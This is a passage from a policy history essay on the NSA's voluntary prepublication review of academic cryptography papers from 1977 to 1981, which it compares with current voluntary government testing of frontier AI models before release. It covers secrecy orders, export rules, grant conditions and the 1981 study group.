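# Voluntary government review of cryptography research and its lessons for AI hazard controls

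## Background: why governments ask to see research and AI models before release

Under voluntary prepublication review, authors choose to show a paper to a government agency before publishing it and may ignore the agency's advice. In the main American case, which began in 1981 and lasted about a decade, the National Security Agency (NSA) invited academics to submit their manuscripts on cryptography, the study of secret writing. US agencies now have a comparable arrangement with artificial intelligence companies, which let officials test new models before outside users get them and are formally free to refuse. In both cases, officials thought a private party was about to release something dangerous and doubted that the law would let them stop it, so they asked to see it first.

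### Ciphers, keys and the 1976 paper

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back. Using it also requires a key, which the sender and receiver keep secret. One simple cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet, and its key is the number of places. It has only 25 useful keys, so anyone can try them all. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 and that banks came to rely on, has keys of 56 binary digits, so an attacker would have to try about 72 quadrillion keys to cover them all.

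Cryptographers normally assume that an enemy knows the cipher and lacks only the key, since the enemy can get hold of a machine and study it. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) added that many business uses require the cipher to be public, and even standard. An army can try to keep its cipher designs secret, but a banking network mostly can't, because one bank's machines have to communicate with another's. So once businesses wanted encryption, somebody was going to publish cipher designs.

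The paper, by two researchers at Stanford University, is famous for addressing a different problem. Two people who want to use an ordinary cipher must first share a key, and in 1976 that meant sending it by courier or registered mail. This was tolerable for embassies but unworkable for a large network, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of users. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users make 499,500. It was also too slow for a firm that wanted to talk to a new customer the same day.

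Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which each user lists an enciphering key in a public directory and keeps a deciphering key secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the secret key can read. The scheme works only if nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one in a realistic amount of time. The 1976 paper largely left open how to build a full system of this kind. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical one, known as RSA, the following year.

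Diffie and Hellman did give a way for two strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Landau, Kent and colleagues (1994), in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, explain it with two users called Alice and Bob, and small numbers are enough to show the trick:

- Alice and Bob agree openly on a base, 5, and a prime number, 23.
- Alice secretly picks 6. She computes 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
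- Bob secretly picks 15. He computes 5¹⁵, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
- Alice raises 19 to her secret power, 6, and takes the remainder. Bob raises 8 to his, 15, and does the same. Both get 2, and that is their key.

The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19. To get the key, she has to work backwards from a remainder to a secret power. She can do that on paper when the prime is 23. For a prime of about a thousand binary digits, Landau and colleagues estimated that Alice and Bob need some 2,000 multiplications, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations using the fastest methods known in 1994.

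Digital signatures use related mathematics to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A signed message can still be readable, so signatures gave intelligence agencies much less trouble than encryption did.

### The NSA's two missions and its three fears

The NSA breaks foreign codes (signals intelligence) and protects American ones (communications security). These jobs conflict because a cipher strong enough to protect an American bank is also strong enough to protect a foreign ministry. Landau and colleagues thought it difficult, if not impossible, to make strong encryption generally available in the United States without making it available abroad.

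The NSA had to weigh protecting communications against being able to read them when the National Bureau of Standards, the government's standards office, asked for its help with DES, a cipher for unclassified federal data. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an NSA history since declassified, records that the agency was divided over whether to get involved. One camp held that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's. The agency did take part, and the argument then moved to the length of the key. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA tried to persuade IBM, which had designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the work of trying every key, so searching 56-bit keys took 256 times as much work as searching 48-bit keys, and 64-bit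 keys would have taken 256 times as much again.

At first, the NSA hardly needed to think about private customers. Johnson writes that public cryptography had no market until 1971, when Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure the messages from a cash dispenser. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, was still puzzled that young academics cared so much about the subject. He told Stanford Magazine that the only buyers he knew of were governments and drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that commercial computers would need protection that the government was not going to supply.

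*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a background paper for a National Academies panel, describes three fears that would lead the agency to want to see researchers' papers.

The obvious fear was that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not easily break. Even weak ciphers were a concern if they became widely used. Landau and colleagues note that most of the world's traffic was still unencrypted in 1994, which let an intelligence service sort it as it arrived and keep only the interesting part. Widespread use of a weak cipher would disrupt this sorting. Inman later said that foreign users took up the academics' ideas much more slowly than he had expected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared. This is one man's recollection, but he was in a good position to know, and he had every reason at the time to believe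 the opposite.

The NSA also feared that open discussion would alert foreign states to the weakness of the codes they already had. A government that learns its cipher is weak will buy a better one, and years of codebreaking are wasted. Johnson reports that one group within the agency concluded that the NSA should do nothing, because any public discussion would advertise the problem, especially to Third World governments. On that view, a campaign to control cryptography papers could itself cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

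Publication could also endanger American codes, because an academic who knew nothing of classified work might still publish a principle that US equipment relied on. That equipment stayed in use for decades. By Wallerstein's account, some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to serve until 2030. The agency extended the life of old machines by modifying them a little at a time, and faster publication would have ended that practice.

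An agency with fears of this kind has trouble explaining them. Hellman had tried to stay out of the NSA's way and asked its staff which areas of research to avoid, but they would not tell him. Bureaucratic habit may have been one reason. Another was that people could learn where the secrets are from a list of forbidden topics.

Security was also part of the case for publishing. Landau and colleagues report that for several years in the 1970s, Soviet agents listened to thousands of business calls that IBM executives made over the company's private microwave network. Wallerstein adds that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with commercial data, so too much secrecy about cryptography could weaken the country it was supposed to protect. In 1981 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, proposed that policy should weigh any threat to military and diplomatic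 security against civilian cryptography's contribution to the nation's social and economic strength. Inman eventually took a similar view. Asked decades later whether he would make the same choices again, he told Stanford Magazine that he would have wanted to know how quickly the new systems could be ready to protect companies as well as the government.

### Frontier models, capability tests and filters

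A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make one by training a very large program on text and other data. They do not write its abilities in line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. An expert can see what is in a paper by reading it, but reviewing a model requires lengthy questioning by someone who knows what to ask.

In a capability test, testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software and writing a program that exploits it, and count the successes. If the score passes an agreed threshold, the developer or the government treats the model as having a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable serious harm. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have failed tasks it can do if the testers prompted it badly.

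A developer that finds such an ability can hold the model back or release it behind a safety filter. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here "hazardous" and "harmless". It can check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and it blocks whatever it labels hazardous. It can miss hazardous text and block harmless text. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and its filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. The filter will block about a thousand harmless requests a day and at most ten dangerous ones, so nearly all the requests it blocks will be false positives, or harmless requests blocked by mistake.

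Tests and filters both depend on somebody knowing what is dangerous, and an AI company may want the government's help with that. Much of what separates a working weapon from a textbook description is classified, so a company's own scientists may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about weapons design is a real advance or wrong but plausible. Similarly, an intelligence agency may know of computer attack methods and targets that no company has seen. The government doesn't have the model, so it would need access from the company to check the model's answers.

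Companies have gone to the NSA for security expertise before. Landau (2015) recalls in *Under the Radar* that Google turned to the agency after finding intruders in Gmail accounts. The decision was loudly criticised, but she thought it sensible because no other part of government had the expertise. A company that seeks such help may not receive the full results. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 order behind the present testing programme, provides for a classified test of models' computer-attack abilities and for sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

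Officials want access to AI models before release partly because a model that finds software flaws will find them for anyone who uses it. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the purpose as giving agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses before their public release. Offence and defence are also the NSA's two long-standing missions. The agency's deputy director has said it wants access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

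### Timeline

- November 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish *New Directions in Cryptography*.
- July 1977: An NSA employee warns the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, that cryptography papers may break arms-export rules.
- June and October 1978: The Patent Office lifts secrecy orders, which forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, on two encryption devices.
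- February 1981: The Public Cryptography Study Group, a nine-member body that the American Council on Education had set up, reports in favour of voluntary review by the NSA.
- About 1991: The review falls out of use after roughly a decade.
- April 1993: The White House proposes the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with spare keys in government hands.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
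- May 2026: Google and Microsoft are among several companies that agree to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit powerful models for review before release.
- August 2026: The administration completes the voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports the following month.
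- October 2026: The framework is still not public, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists the choice of models it covers among the things outsiders do not know.

### What an agreement has to settle

Anyone drafting an arrangement like these has to start with the law, because a request means something different when the agency could forbid publication, and the people receiving it will want to know whether it can. The drafters then need a procedure that sets out what the author or company hands over, how long officials may keep it, and who hears complaints. They also have to decide what to do about people who never agreed to take part, such as foreign researchers, authors who just post their work, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

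Defining the danger is probably harder, because the officials who know most about it are the least free to explain it. For AI, someone must also turn the definition into a filter that runs on every request, and a vague definition would make the filter refuse harmless requests. Both sides also need a limit on how hard the government may press a company that says no, because a developer that expects to lose contracts or permission to sell its product if it declines is not really volunteering.

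## Establishing what the law can compel: secrecy orders, export rules and grant terms, 1977 to 1981

Between 1977 and 1981, US officials tried three legal means of restricting cryptographic work outside the government. They could order patent applicants to keep inventions secret, require a licence to send technical information abroad, and attach conditions to research grants. None of these powers had been designed for mathematicians, and it took several years of confrontations to establish their limits.

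### Secrecy orders

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to use an invention, at that time for 17 years, in return for disclosing it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government could keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House Committee on Government Operations report based on a nine-month inquiry, describes the procedure. Patent Office examiners with security clearances compared every application with lists of sensitive subjects from the defence agencies, and showed the agencies any application that matched. If the head of an agency thought that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents had to issue a secrecy order, even if he disagreed.

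In the 1979 fiscal year, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, usually because a government employee or contractor had filed them. The other 43 could have surprised private inventors.

A secrecy order lasted a year, and the agency could have it renewed. Until March 1979, agencies did not have to justify renewals, because the Act suspended the one-year limit during a national emergency and President Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation was still in force. An inventor who wilfully disclosed the invention risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison or both, and could also lose the patent application. An inventor could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after a petition to remove the order had failed. The Patent Office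 knew of three such appeals since 1958, and it rescinded each order before the Secretary reached a decision. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified, and the Justice Department had never prosecuted anyone for breaking one.

The Act also promised compensation, which the House Committee on Government Operations called "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. The defence agencies held that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only intended customer and decided not to buy.

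George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds basic research at universities. A foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request. Disobeying it could bring the fine and the prison term. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal.

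Davida could hardly have obeyed the secrecy order. He first learned of it in a telephone call, while several students waiting to see him listened. He had put some of the material in a grant proposal, and the departmental secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He was supposed to name the people who had received the report, which would have drawn his colleagues into the affair, and he worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

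The university's chancellor wrote to the NSF's director for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. The Patent Office rescinded the order in June. Admiral Inman later called the order a bureaucratic error. He said that the material had already appeared in the open literature and that middle managers had been able to request an order without review by their superiors. After the publicity brought the case to his attention, he set up a committee of senior staff to review such requests, and the committee found this order unwarranted.

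Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order at about the same time, on a cheap voice scrambler for radio and telephone users. Inman told the journal *Science* that his reviewers had disagreed about the device and that he, rather than middle management, had chosen to err on the side of national security. He also said the case had gone through the new review procedure, but the order predated that procedure. He may have been describing a later decision to keep the order in force.

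Nicolai accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the secrecy order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in February 1980. Inman complained to Congress that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicist on the same day, and that the NSA had helped market the product, since customers would assume that a scrambler the agency wanted to restrict was good.

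Publicity seems to have been the main reason the government withdrew both orders. Davida's order was also indefensible because his idea had already been published and could not be made secret again. Inman gave no such explanation for withdrawing the Seattle order, but his staff had been split over it from the start, which must have made it harder to defend in the newspapers.

A bigger limitation for the NSA was that the Act applied only to people who sought a patent. Inman thought the press had treated him unfairly over Davida, and he pointed out that if Davida had simply published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". That was a fair defence of the agency's motives, but it also showed cryptographers that they could avoid an order by publishing instead of applying for a patent. Landau notes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that algorithms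 and scientific papers were not patentable in any case. By 1980 the NSA had largely stopped relying on the Act. It had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and kept seven, six of which covered inventions more than 40 years old. The Patent Office still used the Act against Israeli researchers in 1987.

### Export rules

Export control applied more broadly, at least as written. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a list of munitions that included speech scramblers, cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Anyone exporting a listed item needed a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The department sent cryptography applications to the NSA for technical evaluation. The department could refuse a licence whenever it thought the export inadvisable for reasons of world peace, national security or foreign policy, and it could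 revoke one without notice.

The definition of an export covered many ordinary academic activities. Mailing a manuscript abroad counted, as did describing unpublished technical data to a foreigner at a conference in the United States. Published information was exempt, but a footnote made the person seeking publication responsible for getting any required government approval. Publishing a cryptography paper without that approval might therefore break the rules, even though the paper would be exempt once it was in print.

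In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the IEEE, wrote to warn the society about these rules. The IEEE had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* later discovered that he worked for the NSA. He complained that the society was "publishing and exporting technical articles on encryption", and he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's work. He said that the authors and the society might face prosecution. The IEEE was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University in October, with more such papers.

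The universities took the letter seriously. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper, although Landau reports that he and his co-authors later decided to resume. At Stanford, Hellman asked the university's counsel, John Schwartz, whether he was breaking the law. Three days before the symposium, Schwartz told him that he was not. The rules on classified information did not cover unclassified research on cryptography. A broad reading of the arms-export law might cover a public talk, but it was unclear whether a prosecution on that basis would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz noted that there was at least one contrary view, Meyer's. Hellman later recalled also being told, less formally, that Stanford would defend him, but "we can't go to jail for you".

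Two of Hellman's graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were supposed to present papers at Cornell. According to Stanford Magazine, Schwartz recommended against it because they were not employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and because a long court case would be tougher on a student than on a tenured professor. Both wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families, they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman gave the talks. The government took no action in response.

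The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, without prompting from any NSA official. The committee had interviewed scientists and officials and reviewed more than 200 pages of documents, but it published only a short summary of its classified study, so outsiders could not check the finding. The finding is plausible, because Meyer wrote on Inman's first day as director, which would have been an odd time for the agency to start a campaign. Whether the NSA prompted him matters less than it might seem, because the lawyers at MIT and Stanford were worried about the regulations, which were equally vague either way. The committee also concluded that the ambiguity of the federal rules was creating uncertainty that was bad for scholarship.

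In May 1978 the Justice Department decided that Meyer's reading of the rules was probably unconstitutional. President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, had asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel about the rules. In *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office advised that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place, which US courts rarely allow. It concluded that because the scheme lacked meaningful safeguards, the government could not constitutionally apply it to cryptographic ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed. But the office thought that requiring researchers to submit papers before publication might be constitutional, if the requirement had proper procedural safeguards and precisely drawn guidelines.

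This opinion could have reassured many researchers, but few knew about it because Press treated it as confidential advice. It became public only in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it in a hearing record. Inman testified that he disagreed with it, that it did not bind the NSA and that he had been pleased to find a court on his side. He was referring to *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which a company appealed its conviction for exporting data on rocket and missile parts without a licence. The appeals court rejected the company's free-speech argument, but only after interpreting the rules narrowly, as covering data with a significant connection to specific items on the munitions list. The Justice Department's lawyers replied that the ruling supported controls on blueprints but did not settle whether the government could control ideas. They seem to have had the stronger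 argument, since the court upheld the rules only under its narrow reading.

Inman had already conceded in a January 1979 speech that he knew of no limits on publishing nongovernmental cryptography within the United States or on exporting the publications.

In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department tried to calm researchers by explaining that general mathematics and basic theory did not need a licence and that the footnote did not require review before publication. However, the rules still covered algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and disclosing technical data to foreigners in a talk still needed approval. A paper on public-key cryptography could easily contain both basic theory and such an algorithm, so the newsletter was least helpful to the researchers with most reason to worry. By September the department had issued no licences that year for cryptographic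 technical data. When the department proposed narrower rules in 1981, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* approved applying them in some cases, such as licensing deals to help foreign firms acquire technology, but warned that they could still be unconstitutional in a number of applications.

Export rules worked better for keeping foreign scientists out of meetings. Also in February 1980, the Commerce Department, which ran separate export controls on civilian technology, told the organisers of a California conference on computer memory to withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The president of the society running the conference learned that an offence could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and he cabled the scientists to withdraw the invitations. The Chinese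 scientists were already on their way, and the department admitted them on conditions, including that every foreign scientist promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. The organisers gave in within days, without a court order, although the legal basis was no better tested than Meyer's. Unlike the IEEE, which had received a letter from a private address, they had direct instructions from the department that enforced the rules.

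### Grant terms

The government had a stronger legal position when it was paying for the research. A Justice Department witness told the House subcommittee that the courts might stop a person from disclosing information protected by an agreement with the government, even if the disclosure posed no grave danger. If the person had no such agreement, no statute applied and there was no extraordinary danger, "the Government may have no remedy at all".

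The NSA had difficulty controlling cryptography research because the NSF was funding it. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control over all cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official who met them, had heard something similar in 1975 and had asked the foundation's lawyers, who found no such law. The visitors dropped the subject, apart from an offhand remark that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them cryptography proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret reviews, in which the NSA would oppose a grant without saying why. A few weeks later the NSA thanked the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of its grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his own managers that he had agreed to no such thing and did not feel qualified to do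 it.

Reading the proposals did not help the NSA much at first. Rivest developed RSA with the help of an NSF grant that the NSA had reviewed and approved. His application "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history that Stanford Magazine quotes.

In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to two proposals, from Rivest and his RSA co-author Leonard Adleman. Wallerstein reports that Inman wrote to the NSF about both. The NSA had decided that openly publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security, and it proposed that the two men seek its support instead. On 14 August an NSF official told Adleman by telephone that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". The NSF was still willing to fund his work on chip design and on the difficulty of problems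 in number theory, but not his work on cryptography.

Inman called Adleman the next day to offer NSA money, and Adleman turned it down. He thought that if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused, he might lose his funding without due process.

Inman gave *Science* a milder explanation, saying that the NSA wanted to start funding cryptography research and that these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. This may well have been true, since the NSF's director had suggested in 1978 that the NSA set up an unclassified programme of $2 million to $3 million. But the NSA had told the NSF that publishing the results would be dangerous, and Adleman reasonably suspected that the money would come with restrictions.

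The dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 August. In December the NSF approved Adleman's grant, with a new clause in the award letter. The clause required him to tell the foundation immediately about any results that might need to be classified, to let it review them before he published or circulated them, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all related notes and papers. The NSF had no authority to classify anything itself, so in practice it would have to consult an agency that did.

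MIT, where Rivest worked, found that the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA and other specialists at the same time for comment. The clause would mainly have changed the timing, by letting the NSA examine a sensitive result before most other people knew it existed. Under MIT's practice, the NSA learned of a result along with everyone else and had to object quickly. MIT and the NSF eventually agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. The delay was partly due to Rivest mistakenly sending in his renewal application a year early.

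The NSF had obtained a delay from Adleman that the government probably could not have imposed on an author without a grant. But the grant clause relied on researchers to notice that a result was sensitive, and the NSA had been unwilling to tell people like Hellman which subjects were sensitive. The clause also did not bind researchers who had other funding. The NSA could expect more cooperation from military funders, and according to its internal history, Inman secured a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA.

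### Why both sides had reason to bargain

In December 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations reported that it had found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims of authority over cryptography research, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were classified from birth. It called export controls a "vague but constant threat" to researchers. It also rejected Inman's excuse for the Davida order, saying that the Act makes the head of the agency responsible for the decision.

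The committee wanted Congress to consider letting the Commissioner of Patents refuse a request for secrecy. It urged the State Department to rewrite ITAR to meet the constitutional objections and the NSF to resist NSA involvement in its cryptography programmes on security grounds. These were only recommendations, but they came from a committee of Congress, which would have had to pass any new law. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) gave similar advice the following June in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department. They said officials should avoid using ITAR against scientific talks and papers, and should help inventors revise their patent applications to avoid secrecy orders where possible.

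The NSA could delay a patent, help block an export of equipment and influence some grants, but it had no dependable way to stop an American without a grant from publishing a paper. Each attempt to use these powers also brought bad publicity, and a serious attempt to enforce them risked a court ruling that left the agency worse off.

An internal panel had given Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary cooperation. According to Stanford Magazine, he seems to have tried for a law first. His model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The NSA's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was worried about academic freedom. The panel had already concluded that the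 damage was too serious to do nothing, which left voluntary cooperation.

The law was mostly on the academics' side, but they could not be sure of that, which is one reason they wanted a deal. The Justice Department's opinion was secret until 1980, and as late as that September the NSA had not given a copy to the academics negotiating with it. Another reason is that even a weak prosecution would have been an ordeal for a graduate student.

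The academics also had reason to fear a stronger law. In March 1979 the government had used the Atomic Energy Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, so a ban on publication could succeed if a statute supported it. A bill before the House in May 1980 would have let the Secretary of Defense prohibit the publication of information about anything on the munitions list. Landau reports that the NSA said it preferred a voluntary agreement but made clear to the academics that it was also considering asking for legal authority to review papers. Inman's first bill had failed, but the next one might pass, especially if a publication did real harm.

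Many cryptographers were willing to help anyway. Cipher Deavours, an editor of *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee's chairman that the journal had lost three articles in three years after NSA officials intervened. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA himself and asked for a reply in about two weeks. Three months later an official telephoned and asked him not to publish it, saying "it would hurt us". Deavours was prepared to withhold the paper but "wanted a decent reason" for doing so.

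This is one editor's account, but it suggests that a polite request could achieve more than any of the NSA's legal powers. It also suggests that the agency was wasting the goodwill such requests depended on, as the committee feared. Authors in Deavours's position needed a deadline and an explanation. The NSA could easily promise a deadline, but it often could not explain itself.

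## Agreeing on a voluntary procedure: the cryptography review scheme of 1981

In February 1981, a committee of academics and one NSA lawyer recommended that cryptographers send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any objection "to the extent feasible", and authors could ignore the reply. Cipher Deavours had wanted a quick answer and a decent reason when the agency asked him to withhold his Enigma paper. Authors like him could now expect a quick answer, but how much explanation they received still depended on what the NSA thought it could safely tell them.

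### Inman's case for restraint

Admiral Inman had been looking for a compromise since October 1978, when he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He wanted to discuss what lay between "that's classified" and "that's academic freedom". He argued his case more fully in a speech in January 1979, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes at length. He repeated the agency's fear that open publication would lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers. He did not want to stop private research, which he thought could help the government as well as business. But he disagreed with people who thought the government had too much power over it. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, quotes him as saying that "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little".

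Inman thought any legal restriction on publishing should cover only a "central core" of information likely to do discernible harm, and that the law should describe this core as clearly as secrecy allowed. He thought the government should bear the burden of proof and get a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that could handle secrets. He also wanted full and prompt compensation for anyone who lost money because of a restriction.

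The voluntary scheme had no judge and offered no compensation. In principle, authors needed neither because they could refuse. But an author who felt unable to refuse would have had more protection under the compulsory system Inman described.

In March 1980 Inman told a House subcommittee that regulation would not work unless researchers agreed to it. He also said that the government had already examined every idea academics had published, usually some years earlier. His staff worried about how far the same academics might get in ten years. If he was right, most papers in the early 1980s would be harmless and reviewers would find little to object to, at least at first.

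Nobody outside the government could check this. Inman said that the House Intelligence Committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication, and he suggested that the subcommittee ask for that committee's conclusions without the details. This was sensible, because elected representatives with access to the secrets are more believable than the agency. But researchers would still have had to rely on somebody else's judgement.

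Inman testified alongside George Davida, whose cipher device had received a secrecy order in 1978, and David Kahn, who wrote *The Codebreakers*, a history of cryptography. Inman had raised the possibility of restricting applications and leaving theory alone. Davida answered that the two often differed little in computer science, since anyone with a microprocessor could quickly turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine. Kahn thought that policing ideas was impossible and that trying would do more harm than good. Inman agreed that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, which was part of his case for asking researchers to cooperate.

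In private, the NSA also considered its position weak. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of secret lectures for newcomers to the field, Boak (1981) called the government's leverage over academics "rather limited". The agency had made some "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons research, but the public did not see a comparable danger. Government grants paid for most serious unclassified work in cryptography, which might have given officials influence over it. But many of the people who ran the grant programmes had come from universities and sympathised with the researchers. Boak expected the outcome to depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws or money.

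He also thought that talking to intelligent outsiders, even opponents, would add to the NSA's knowledge, and that private inventions might fill gaps in the government's equipment. Boak's lectures stayed secret for decades (an appeals panel declassified the text in October 2015), so he had no reason to flatter the academics. The lectures are good evidence that the NSA's offer to cooperate was more than a public relations exercise, although the agency's weakness seems to have been the main motive.

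### Nine members and no clearances

Participants at a May 1979 meeting held by the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, recommended setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF agreed to pay for it. The group first met in Washington on 31 March 1980 and had until the end of the year to define the problem, set out the competing positions and recommend a way to reconcile them.

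Werner Baum, a dean at Florida State University, chaired the group. He had been chancellor of Davida's university at the time of the secrecy order. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society, and four other members represented the IEEE itself, the Association for Computing Machinery, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The other three were Ira Michael Heyman, the incoming chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley; Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors; and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel.

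Deavours, who edited a cryptography journal, sat in on the second meeting. He wrote to Heyman that few of the members knew anything about cryptology, which was like "gathering a group of biologists to assess research in physics". Some members were or had been NSA consultants, so he doubted their impartiality. His complaint about expertise is only partly fair, because the group had to design a procedure that authors would accept, and representatives of the authors' professional societies were well suited to that. But a group with so little expertise was in a poor position to argue with the NSA about how dangerous publication was.

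The members could not examine the NSA's secret evidence either. Wallerstein records that they neither sought nor obtained security clearances, but he does not say why. One likely reason is that clearance requires a promise of secrecy, which would be awkward for people who had to defend their conclusions to colleagues in public. Courts could also enforce that promise. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 against a former CIA employee over a book about the agency's unclassified activities.

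To get past this, Schwartz suggested that the group provisionally accept that private cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. He asked the members to take this on faith because he could not show them the evidence. At first they had not wanted to be bound by national security restrictions, but they eventually adopted the idea as a working hypothesis.

Heyman, who ran the meeting on 29 May 1980, said that the NSA considered existing law inadequate and wanted something similar to the Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear information. The best version, in his summary, would be "voluntary", a word the minutes put in quotation marks. The group then tried to work out which devices and ideas were at issue, and found that even federal agencies disagreed about what the existing laws covered. It voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, while leaving open whether one was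 desirable.

According to Pierce, the NSA wanted a new law that would either require review before publication or punish publication afterwards. The law would have covered an undefined core of material "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". In either version, publishing such material without an NSA licence would have been a crime.

The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy. Its members had been willing to assume the danger was real while they explored the options, but they would not recommend a criminal law on that basis. So the NSA's refusal to share its evidence, though understandable, probably prevented it from getting the stronger system. The group also thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice.

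The members took some time to settle on a fully voluntary system. In September 1980 a subcommittee under Heyman drafted a plan that was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors would choose whether to submit their papers, but if the NSA objected to a paper and could not reach agreement with its author, a committee would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. An author who had volunteered a paper might therefore have ended up in court. In October the group asked Heyman to prepare a revised and expanded recommendation for the voluntary approach. In the final version, neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the NSA's advice.

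### How a paper went through review

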